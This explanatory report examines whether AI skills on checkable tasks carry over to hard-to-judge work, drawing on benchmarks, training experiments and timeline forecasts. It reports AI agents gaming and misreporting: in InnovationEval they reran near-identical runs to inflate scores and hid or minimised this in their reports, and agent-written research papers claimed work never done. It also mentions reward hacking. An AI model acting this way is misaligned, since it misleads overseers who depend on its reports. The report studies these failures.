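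*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. The lack of passes partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, the test will always consist of tasks they still fail. The average scores are therefore more informative than the number of passes.

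### Two models that tie on benchmarks but not at work

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

Some of the 17-point gap could be due to chance. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the true gap could easily be 10 or 25 points.

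In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, and the two tied on Epoch's tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next model improved on both measures, while OpenAI's improved only on the index. OpenAI's results fit the stall view, in which checkable skills keep improving and hard-to-judge ones don't, but Anthropic's show that frontier models in autumn 2026 didn't have to stall. The difference probably comes from something in training that benchmarks hardly measure, because they mostly cover work that is easy to grade. That could be a better grader, but it could also be more data from human experts or a different choice about how the model should behave.

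Hong also found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key results. They preferred their own output to better human work. A training grader with this preference would give the highest rewards to answers like the model's own, so training would do little to move the policy towards the better human work. Meta's researchers found a similar bias in graders that compared sections of scientific papers, and reduced it by revising the rubrics.

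### Freelance projects and production code

AI agents have made clear progress on freelance work graded by humans. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

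The rise in the automation rate on freelance projects counts in favour of the view that graders will keep improving, since experts grade the work and a model can't raise its score just by exploiting an AI grader's mistakes. However, training explains only part of the rise, because the newer models also ran with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Many freelance projects also have parts that software can check, such as whether a web application runs. Models could raise the automation rate by getting those parts right more often, without improving at design or taste.

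Programming has some of the best automatic checks, but a program can pass every test and still be so badly organized that nobody wants to maintain it. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, therefore requires models to solve difficult coding tasks while meeting the standards of a production codebase. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figures for the hardest problems: 29.3% for Fable 5, 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. These scores don't show how often working code failed only because of its quality, since a model can also fail by not solving the problem. But a developer who rewards a model only for passing tests has the same kind of rubric gap as in medicine, where training made answers more complete but also much longer.

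### Trying to rediscover a research result

Epoch's InnovationEval tests whether AI agents can carry out a whole research project, from first idea to final analysis. The agents had to invent a way of training language models that would outperform a strong existing method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch also tested agents that knew the technique.

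| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if its slower training is ignored |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorized | Highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorized | Tried SDPO, then gave up after several failed experiments |
| Fable 5 | Given the paper | Below the original |

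GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks, because even the agents that knew the answer fell short.

The agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Picking the best of these runs raises the score without improving quality, as does picking the best of many answers with a grader that can't tell them apart. The transcripts show that both agents recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out.

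The agents' reports were misleading even though this task had a numerical score, so it is still necessary to check how a model achieved its result when there is a metric. Epoch's staff found the reruns by examining the agents' work. A grader that saw only the final reports would have read detailed descriptions of methods that appeared to be new and to produce good results.

InnovationEval is demanding because it compares agents with SDPO, a technique that worked well enough to publish. Many human research projects lead nowhere, so an agent could fall far short of SDPO and still do as well as a typical researcher would with the same time and equipment. InnovationEval has covered only one problem so far.

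### Follow-up papers that scientists could specify

Many research questions have no score to improve, but an expert may still be able to list what any good answer must do. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper, along with the conditions a follow-up would have to meet. Nine frontier agents then each wrote 15 papers in fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

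None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. These papers looked like real follow-ups, so a grader that saw only the text might have scored many of them highly.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies in training. Checking a paper's numbers against its experimental records requires access to those records but little scientific taste, so developers could probably reward agents for passing such a check using graders they already have. The scientists' conditions are harder to supply because each research direction needs someone who knows it well. Even a paper that met every condition could add nothing of interest. Training against fabrication could therefore make AI-written science much more trustworthy without making research judgment trainable.

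### What a metric contributed to alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, AI agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data that would improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much reducing a model's general abilities.

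The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits of longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best.

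The agents could train a model, check its scores on the metric and try something else, while each researcher had to submit a method without using the results to revise it. The comparison is relevant to a developer deciding how to reduce sycophancy, but it isn't a fair comparison of research ability because only the agents could learn from failed ideas.

The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas instead of their own, which suggests that testing mattered more than the starting idea. The agents therefore had little need for the skill that *TASTE* tests, which is judging proposals before anyone has tried them.

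People had already decided that deception was worth reducing, what would count as deception in a test, and how the benchmarks would score it. The agents didn't have to make these judgments, which are some of the hardest in alignment research. The additional tests then checked the benchmarks, as a reference grader checks a training grader.

*TasteVal*, the test of experimental research, also gives models the problem to work on. It measures only how well they design and interpret experiments, although Sherburn's definition of research taste includes the ability to pick interesting problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best attempts of 24 human experts, with at least two experts assigned to each task, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

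But agents also had a metric in InnovationEval, where they did badly, probably because a metric helps most when an agent can run many trials and trust each result. Training runs are slow and their results vary by chance, so an agent may use up its budget before it can tell a small improvement from luck. The agent also has to be able to come up with good solutions. Reducing sycophancy may require only a sensible combination of known methods, while the InnovationEval agents had to beat a strong baseline with a method that was new to them.

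*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise and lack this kind of feedback. It presents unnoticed errors as a greater danger than a failed search for a solution, which would leave everyone aware that the problem remains. Research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A developer could then become confident that a dangerous system was safe. The study of ten failures doesn't contradict this argument, because it covered only problems that benchmarks could already measure. But it does show that the measurable part of the work is larger and closer to automation than one would expect from a general claim that alignment is hard to judge.

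### What individual users have noticed

Individual users sometimes notice problems that no benchmark measures, although their reports are only anecdotes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 works, and Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it had identified none of them on its own, even though it had used other AI agents to criticize every word.

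Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, isn't sure whether the model's poor taste or his own unclear instructions caused this. If it was taste, AI critics may catch factual errors and still miss that a whole piece of work is dull. More rounds of criticism wouldn't fix that unless somebody told the critics to look for it. Mollick was much more positive about a business plan, where his professional judgment is more relevant. He said he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted it.

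The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra are closer to the usual description of reward hacking. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), says the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also reports that the model often does more than the user asked for, and that most feedback on it has been negative. When it was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

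This fits Astra's weaker result on Epoch's tasks, but it is thin evidence about the cause. Users can see that an answer misses the point, but they can't see the reward that produced it. A model could also overdo a task because it misunderstood the request, or because its developer wanted it to act more independently. Some results point the other way. Mowshowitz notes that Astra is well ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with tasks in fields such as healthcare and insurance. Part of Astra's lead came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data.

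### Why results alone can't reveal what made a task trainable

Developers of frontier models don't publish which tasks they trained with which graders, so it's hard to tell why a model does poorly on expert-graded work. If a model makes cluttered charts, its developer may never have trained it on charts, or may have used a grader that rewards including more data. The developer may also have used an excellent grader on a model that almost never produced a clean chart to reward. The charts would look the same in each case, but only a grader that rewards clutter would be direct evidence for the stall view.

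Success is just as hard to interpret. If the next model makes excellent charts, its developer may have built a better grader, bought thousands of examples from designers, or trained the model on programming tasks that also improved its charts. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the same problem in explaining why models' scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. The benchmarks may all draw on some general ability, or companies may be working on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for it. Much of the most important research happens inside frontier companies, where outsiders can't see which explanation is right.

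The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from better graders or from more human examples. If both companies trained heavily on open-ended work and only Anthropic's graders judged quality accurately, the gap would show that better graders can extend the range of trainable tasks. If Anthropic instead relied on more human examples, the gap would suggest that experts are still doing what graders can't. To distinguish these explanations, one of the companies would have to disclose how it trained its model, or train two copies of a model, changing only the grader, and have Epoch's staff mark their work without knowing which copy produced it.

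## Whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to hard-to-judge ones

A model that practises long proofs may learn to plan, notice its mistakes and start again, and those habits could also help it write a better legal memo. If skills carry over well, models can keep getting better at hard-to-judge tasks even without reliable graders, and the graders will improve too. If they carry over poorly, progress on these tasks depends far more on graders and human experts.

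### Whether measured skills rise together

In 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that a stall is unlikely because every capability the company can measure, including the less checkable ones, "has so far followed the same curve". For example, the success rate of Claude's coding agent on the most open-ended problems from Anthropic's staff rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

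Another test measured research judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

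Both results are weaker evidence about hard-to-judge work than they appear. The coding problems were open-ended in that nobody had specified them clearly, but people can often check the solutions. In one example, Claude traced the crashes of tens of thousands of training jobs to a single debugging flag and confirmed the fix. A Claude model also decided which sessions had succeeded. The research test sensibly let the judge see the outcome, which graders usually can't, but it used moments where Anthropic already knew the researcher had chosen poorly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because the moments stayed the same, although it is only about twice its standard error if the two percentages are treated as independent.

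Claiming that two skills follow the same curve also requires a common scale, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has none. Measured by the odds of success, research judgment improved much more slowly than coding, because its rise from 51% to 64% multiplied the odds by 1.7, while coding's rise from 26% to 76% multiplied them by nine. A different scale could give a different answer. Scores on *TASTE* haven't risen, nor have scores on Epoch's work tasks for OpenAI's latest model. Even if every skill had improved at the same rate, that wouldn't show that skills carry over, because Anthropic could have trained its models on each one separately.

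### Ord's objection and the replies to it

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, rejects the assumption that AI skills improve together. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "Assuming capabilities arrive together" among 14 common mistakes in forecasting. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. But mathematicians also have to choose which of infinitely many true statements are interesting, and sometimes they invent a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord doubts that current models can do either. If he is right, skill at proving theorems has not given models these harder-to-judge skills, even within mathematics.

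Hard-to-judge skills could then improve for years along their own curve and level off lower. Early measurements would barely reveal this. Suppose two skills follow S-shaped (logistic) curves, one levelling off at 90% and the other at 45%, and both rise from 10% to 20% in the first year. After the second year they have reached 36% and 31%, a gap that a small test could easily miss, and after the third, 54% and 39%. Anthropic's observation that no curve has bent yet is therefore compatible with a lower plateau for hard-to-judge skills.

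Anthropic offers two answers to this kind of objection. First, models became good at qualitative skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining jokes, so research taste may go the same way. This is a fair reason not to assume a permanent limit, but it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks caused the earlier gains. Second, most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automation could speed research up greatly even if models never acquire good taste. Ord grants that this could be true. But this argument concerns the pace of AI research and gives no reason to expect better novels or legal memos. Anthropic itself calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems.

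### Training on mathematics and testing on conversation

Unlike trends in released models, controlled experiments can separate carry-over from the effects of direct training. The most useful one is in *Where and What to Reward?*, which varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, on 5,000 prompts each with the same settings. Some copies were rewarded by a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one, and others by a reward model trained on human preferences, which was not given a known answer. The last two columns of the table show tests on open-ended requests, scored by another language model.

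| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
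| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier on mathematics alone substantially improved chat performance, producing 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Much of this improvement may come from a base model learning to give orderly answers, which almost any training could teach.

After that, more verifier training seemed to add little. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. A model twice the size, with 8 billion parameters, still scored only 35.6 on AlpacaEval after verifier training on mathematics, compared with 63.6 after chat training. In the other direction, chat training improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems.

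The order of training also mattered. When the chat-trained policy was trained further on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score held steady. So training on checkable tasks can undo some open-ended gains, at least by one measure. Mixing the two kinds of prompts under one reward model kept the mathematics gains and most of the open-ended ones.

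No people judged these answers, and the reward model may favor the same kinds of answers as the AI judge. The chat-trained policy wrote longer responses, but it still led by 14 points on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. The experiments also left out long reasoning before the answer, which could be one of the main ways that practice at mathematics helps with other tasks.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) studied long reasoning by comparing four models that had learned to reason mainly on mathematics with four of their own. They had trained theirs to reason before answering ordinary user requests, with a reward model scoring the final responses. Across three chat tests and one creative writing test, the mathematics-trained models averaged between 8.2 and 37.4, and their own averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. The mathematics-trained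 models came from other teams that used different methods, so part of the difference may be unrelated to carry-over.

Creative writing was a partial exception. One version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics scored 53.2, against 39.1 for the base model. A version that Bhaskar and colleagues trained directly from the base model on user requests scored only slightly higher, at 54.0. Either practice at mathematics helps with writing stories, or the test mostly measures competence that any training brings out.

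Bhaskar and colleagues also trained matched policies with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the AlpacaEval score of one 8-billion-parameter Llama policy from 45.6 to 58.7. Human judges preferred answers from a reasoning policy to those from its non-reasoning counterpart. So reasoning, a habit developed for mathematics, can improve open-ended answers when training rewards its use on them. But reasoning didn't make up for a poor reward. One Llama policy averaged 11.5 on the chat tests before reinforcement learning, 39.0 after training with a strong reward model and only 14.8 with a weak one.

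### Carry-over to other tests with known answers

A larger group of studies trains on mathematics and tests on other subjects, but the tests have known answers. In the best known, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy used reinforcement learning with a verifier, and another imitated a stronger model's worked solutions. They measured carry-over with a transferability index:

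index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

An index of 100 means that other skills improved by the same percentage over their starting scores as mathematics did. With reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 for other reasoning, such as science and planning, and 29.3 for tests of conversation, instruction-following and factual accuracy. With imitation of the solutions that included long reasoning, the index was 68.6 for other reasoning and −41.2 for the second group of tests, which means the model got worse at them.

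The index can be misleading because a test with a low starting score can dominate it. In the second group, the score on a test of conversational questions rose from 10.0 to 28.2, while the other three tests improved by at most 14%. Without that test, the index would be about 5 instead of 29.3. A planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 accounts for most of the 79.6, and without it the index would be about 15. These improvements were real, but they don't suggest that training on mathematics raised skills evenly.

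Other studies also found that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained two models on identical data by both methods and found that imitation sometimes reduced general abilities, while reinforcement learning did not. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more balanced mix of skills than imitation did, but produced limited absolute gains outside mathematics.

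*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves, in a simplified model, that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy the base model already has that works on the training problems, while imitation strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. Checking each step, for example, works on proofs and could also help with a legal memo. But no mathematics problem rewards a model for noticing that a scene in a story is dull, so training on mathematics doesn't directly strengthen that ability.

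### Attempts to put a number on the loss

*AI in 2025* (2025), a review posted on LessWrong, judged that after two years of trying, it was still unclear whether skills carry over from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one. A reader strongly disagreed, arguing that nobody would expect a model with only pre-training to explain a paper or suggest follow-up experiments as well as Claude Opus 4.5. The author replied with a guess that less than 10% of the improvement carries over.

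A commenter proposed measuring how much is lost in transfer by how many more examples a model needs if it trains on a related checkable task instead of the task itself. For example, a model could learn to compare the clarity of two proofs by making such comparisons or by solving olympiad problems. The commenter guessed that learning from olympiad problems would take three to ten times as many examples, but had no experiment to support this figure and added that the ratio would vary because of diminishing returns.

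*Where and What to Reward?* provides a rough check on the guessed range. Training on 1,000 chat prompts gave an AlpacaEval score of 34.8, and training with a verifier on 5,000 checkable prompts gave 29.9 or 35.1, depending on the subjects. That is a ratio of about five checkable prompts to one chat prompt, which is within the range. But 3,000 chat prompts gave 46.4, a score General-Reasoner-4B didn't reach with about 230,000 checkable prompts. A fixed ratio may describe the early gains reasonably well, but it would badly underestimate how many checkable prompts further gains require.

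### Why hard-to-judge skills might lag

If hard-to-judge skills improve more slowly, bad measurement is one possible cause. When a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rescored the policies in *Where and What to Reward?*, the chat-trained policy's lead over the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. The chat-trained policy still led, so the other policy's lag in that experiment probably isn't an artefact of one judge, but the size of the gap in points means little. Measurement is a bigger problem for research proposals, where experts often disagree and a real improvement could go unnoticed.

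Another possibility is that developers put less effort into training these skills, perhaps because practice data is scarce. *AI in 2025* says that models improved most at what developers had explicitly optimized, such as coding, and much less at other things. It also reports that 11% of measured abilities fell between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, though that is only two of 18, whereas none had fallen in earlier comparisons. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* describes Opus 4.6 as the best model available but its prose as worse than its predecessor's. Less effort would explain such cases only if carry-over is also incomplete, because otherwise training on code would have improved the writing too.

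If skills carry over weakly, open-ended quality should stop improving as developers add training on checkable tasks, as happened in the experiments on conversation. The training method caused that plateau, because the same base model improved well beyond it when a reward model scored its answers to chat prompts. That reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences about everyday answers. No comparable collection exists for research proposals, and the disagreements among the *TASTE* researchers suggest that one would be hard to create.

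## Published forecasts and how they treat hard-to-judge skills

To predict when AI will outperform experts at every kind of work, a forecaster has to assume how fast hard-to-judge skills will improve. In one model published in November 2026, changing the assumed rate for one skill moves the predicted date by 20 months.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Much of the recent forecasting starts from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice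 as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

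Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For hard-to-judge work, a bigger limit is that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A benchmark index can rise without any improvement in work graded by experts, as seems to have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters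 expect the first in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of the second before 2028 at 35–65%.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the later change in their forecasts. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, it sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The most aggressive version of the group's August model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

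The group estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup from AI per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
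| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of it, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The February date also depends on a generous starting point. In the median simulation, AI already matched the median human researcher in September 2026 on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Sherburn's *TasteVal* results make that starting point plausible for designing experiments on a given problem, but on *TASTE*, models were still well behind human researchers at judging proposals.

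Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to expert-level work in every field, because they think it requires data from outside AI companies. METR's report therefore gives them no reason to change their minds.

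Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. In one published model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, which is nearly a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Staff reports that AI makes them up to 12 times faster also seem too high. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. A survey of OpenAI's researchers implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. If Tadepalli is right, the 2027 dates for AI research are too early, whatever happens to hard-to-judge skills.

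### One assumption worth 20 months

Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste into two skills. Researchers first try an idea in small experiments, then run the best version at full scale. Transfer is the share of the small-scale gain that still shows up in measurements at full scale. Validity describes how much of that measured gain is a real improvement for the people using the model. Roughly,

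real gain = small-scale gain × transfer × validity

Suppose a new training method raises a small model's test score by 10 points. If 80% of that gain transfers to a large model, the large model's score rises by 8 points. If validity is 50%, meaning half of the rise in test score reflects real improvement for users, they get an improvement worth 4 points.

Developers can train AI to get better at transfer, because they can run the large version and compare the results. Validity is harder to improve, because developers have to notice when a model is gaming the measurement and test the result in real use. Companies face the same problem when choosing research as they do when grading a model's work in training.

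Bodkin measures taste in standard deviations. If taste follows a bell curve among human researchers, a median researcher who gained half a standard deviation would reach about the 69th percentile, and one who gained three would pass about 99.9% of their colleagues. The model measures time in years of progress at the 2025 pace, so one of those years takes six months when research runs twice as fast as it did in 2025.

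In the AI Futures Project's model, as Bodkin describes it, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations in each such year. Bodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 for validity, and with these rates the model predicts top-expert-dominating AI in February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations, the model predicts June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

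The wait is about 7 months from the post's publication in the fast case and 27 months in the slow one. Validity improves six times more slowly in the slow case, but the wait is only about four times longer, plausibly because gains in the other skills keep speeding up research. Both dates also assume that computing power keeps growing by about 180% a year. The slow case is therefore still a forecast of rapid progress. A forecast that represented the stall view would need a rate of improvement in validity close to zero.

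### What supports a fast or a slow rate

The best evidence for fast improvement in research taste comes from *TasteVal*, where frontier models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before.

To convert that into standard deviations, we need to know how much human researchers differ. If a researcher one standard deviation above average needs half the computing power, four doublings a year equal 4 standard deviations. With progress at twice the 2025 pace, that is 2 standard deviations per year of 2025-pace progress. If one standard deviation cuts the computing power needed to a quarter, the rate is 1. So even the most favourable evidence may not justify a rate of 3.

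*TasteVal* also measures something narrower than either of Bodkin's skills. Sherburn ended each run after 40 hours on an H100, a standard AI chip, or 120 hours overall, so *TasteVal* mostly tests the choice of small experiments. It doesn't test whether a gain holds at full scale, and it can't test whether a score was worth raising, because the score is given with each problem.

The nearest evidence on validity is *TASTE*, on which newer models did no better than older ones. That result fits a rate of either 0.5 or zero, and the test is probably too small to distinguish them. The researchers' preferences also may not predict what turns out to be useful.

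A political science test points to the same split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' research ideas with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This suggests that models are further behind at choosing questions than at designing studies, but one round of results can't show how fast either skill is improving.

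The forecast date depends heavily on whether hard-to-verify skills only start later or also improve more slowly. *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (Nielsen, 2026) forecasts that in website and app design, hard-to-verify work will start improving later than easy work but improve just as fast. Suppose validity is 3 standard deviations behind transfer today. If both improve by 3 standard deviations a year, validity stays one year behind. If validity improves by only 0.5 a year while transfer still improves by 3, the gap grows to 5.5 after one year and 8 after two. A single test today would show the same gap in both cases.

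Bodkin has good reasons to expect validity to improve more slowly than transfer, but they don't support 0.5 over, say, 0.2 or 1.5. The AI Futures Project's use of a single rate for all research taste is no better supported, because the measured gains come mainly from tasks with a score. Until someone repeatedly tests the same kind of judgment against real outcomes, the 20-month difference is mostly a matter of opinion.

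### Reed's argument that the signal comes from deployment

One argument that Bodkin cites for slow progress on validity comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay published in May. It argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that excels at everything:

1. Becoming skilled at most kinds of work takes practice, for machines as well as people.
2. AI companies don't have the data to give their models that practice.
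3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulation won't help either. An AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some of the data comes into being only when real people respond to a product or an offer.
5. So for most work outside programming, the data will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy.

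Programming is the exception because people do it in text and leave the text behind. For most other work, the written record consists of advice and commentary. Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. If an AI company cut itself off from the economy, its benchmark scores would rise while real ability fell behind. This is the "Goodhart singularity" of the title.

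Some skills do carry over from checkable tasks, which partly answers the first premise, although the experiments suggest that the gains on open-ended work soon level off. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) offers a stronger reply, at least for AI research. Reed credits Patel with an earlier version of the deployment argument, but by November Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030. Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without showing that it can ask profound questions. AI research should need that ability even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains better models, which it can test in its own data centers.

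Reed could accept all of this, since the essay is about what happens after AI research is automated. Patel expects automated research to fit so much progress into a year that models soon match experts in every field. This requires models to become good lawyers or managers either with little practice or with practice that AI companies can arrange themselves.

Companies may be able to get more of this data than Reed allows, because law firms and hospitals keep drafts, corrections and records of what happened next. The data therefore exists for many tasks, but it is unclear how much companies would have to pay for it. Reed concedes that AI companies could also recreate parts of the economy themselves, though this would be slow and expensive.

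Many tasks also don't need a market to judge them. Reed mentions that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. That is a serious grading failure, but a developer can discover it by hiring a few experienced programmers. Professional annotators could likewise tell that training had improved a model's short stories. The fourth premise is more convincing for negotiation, pricing or running for office, where success consists of how other people respond. A legal memo is in between, because another lawyer can find most of its faults but only a court can settle whether a new argument works.

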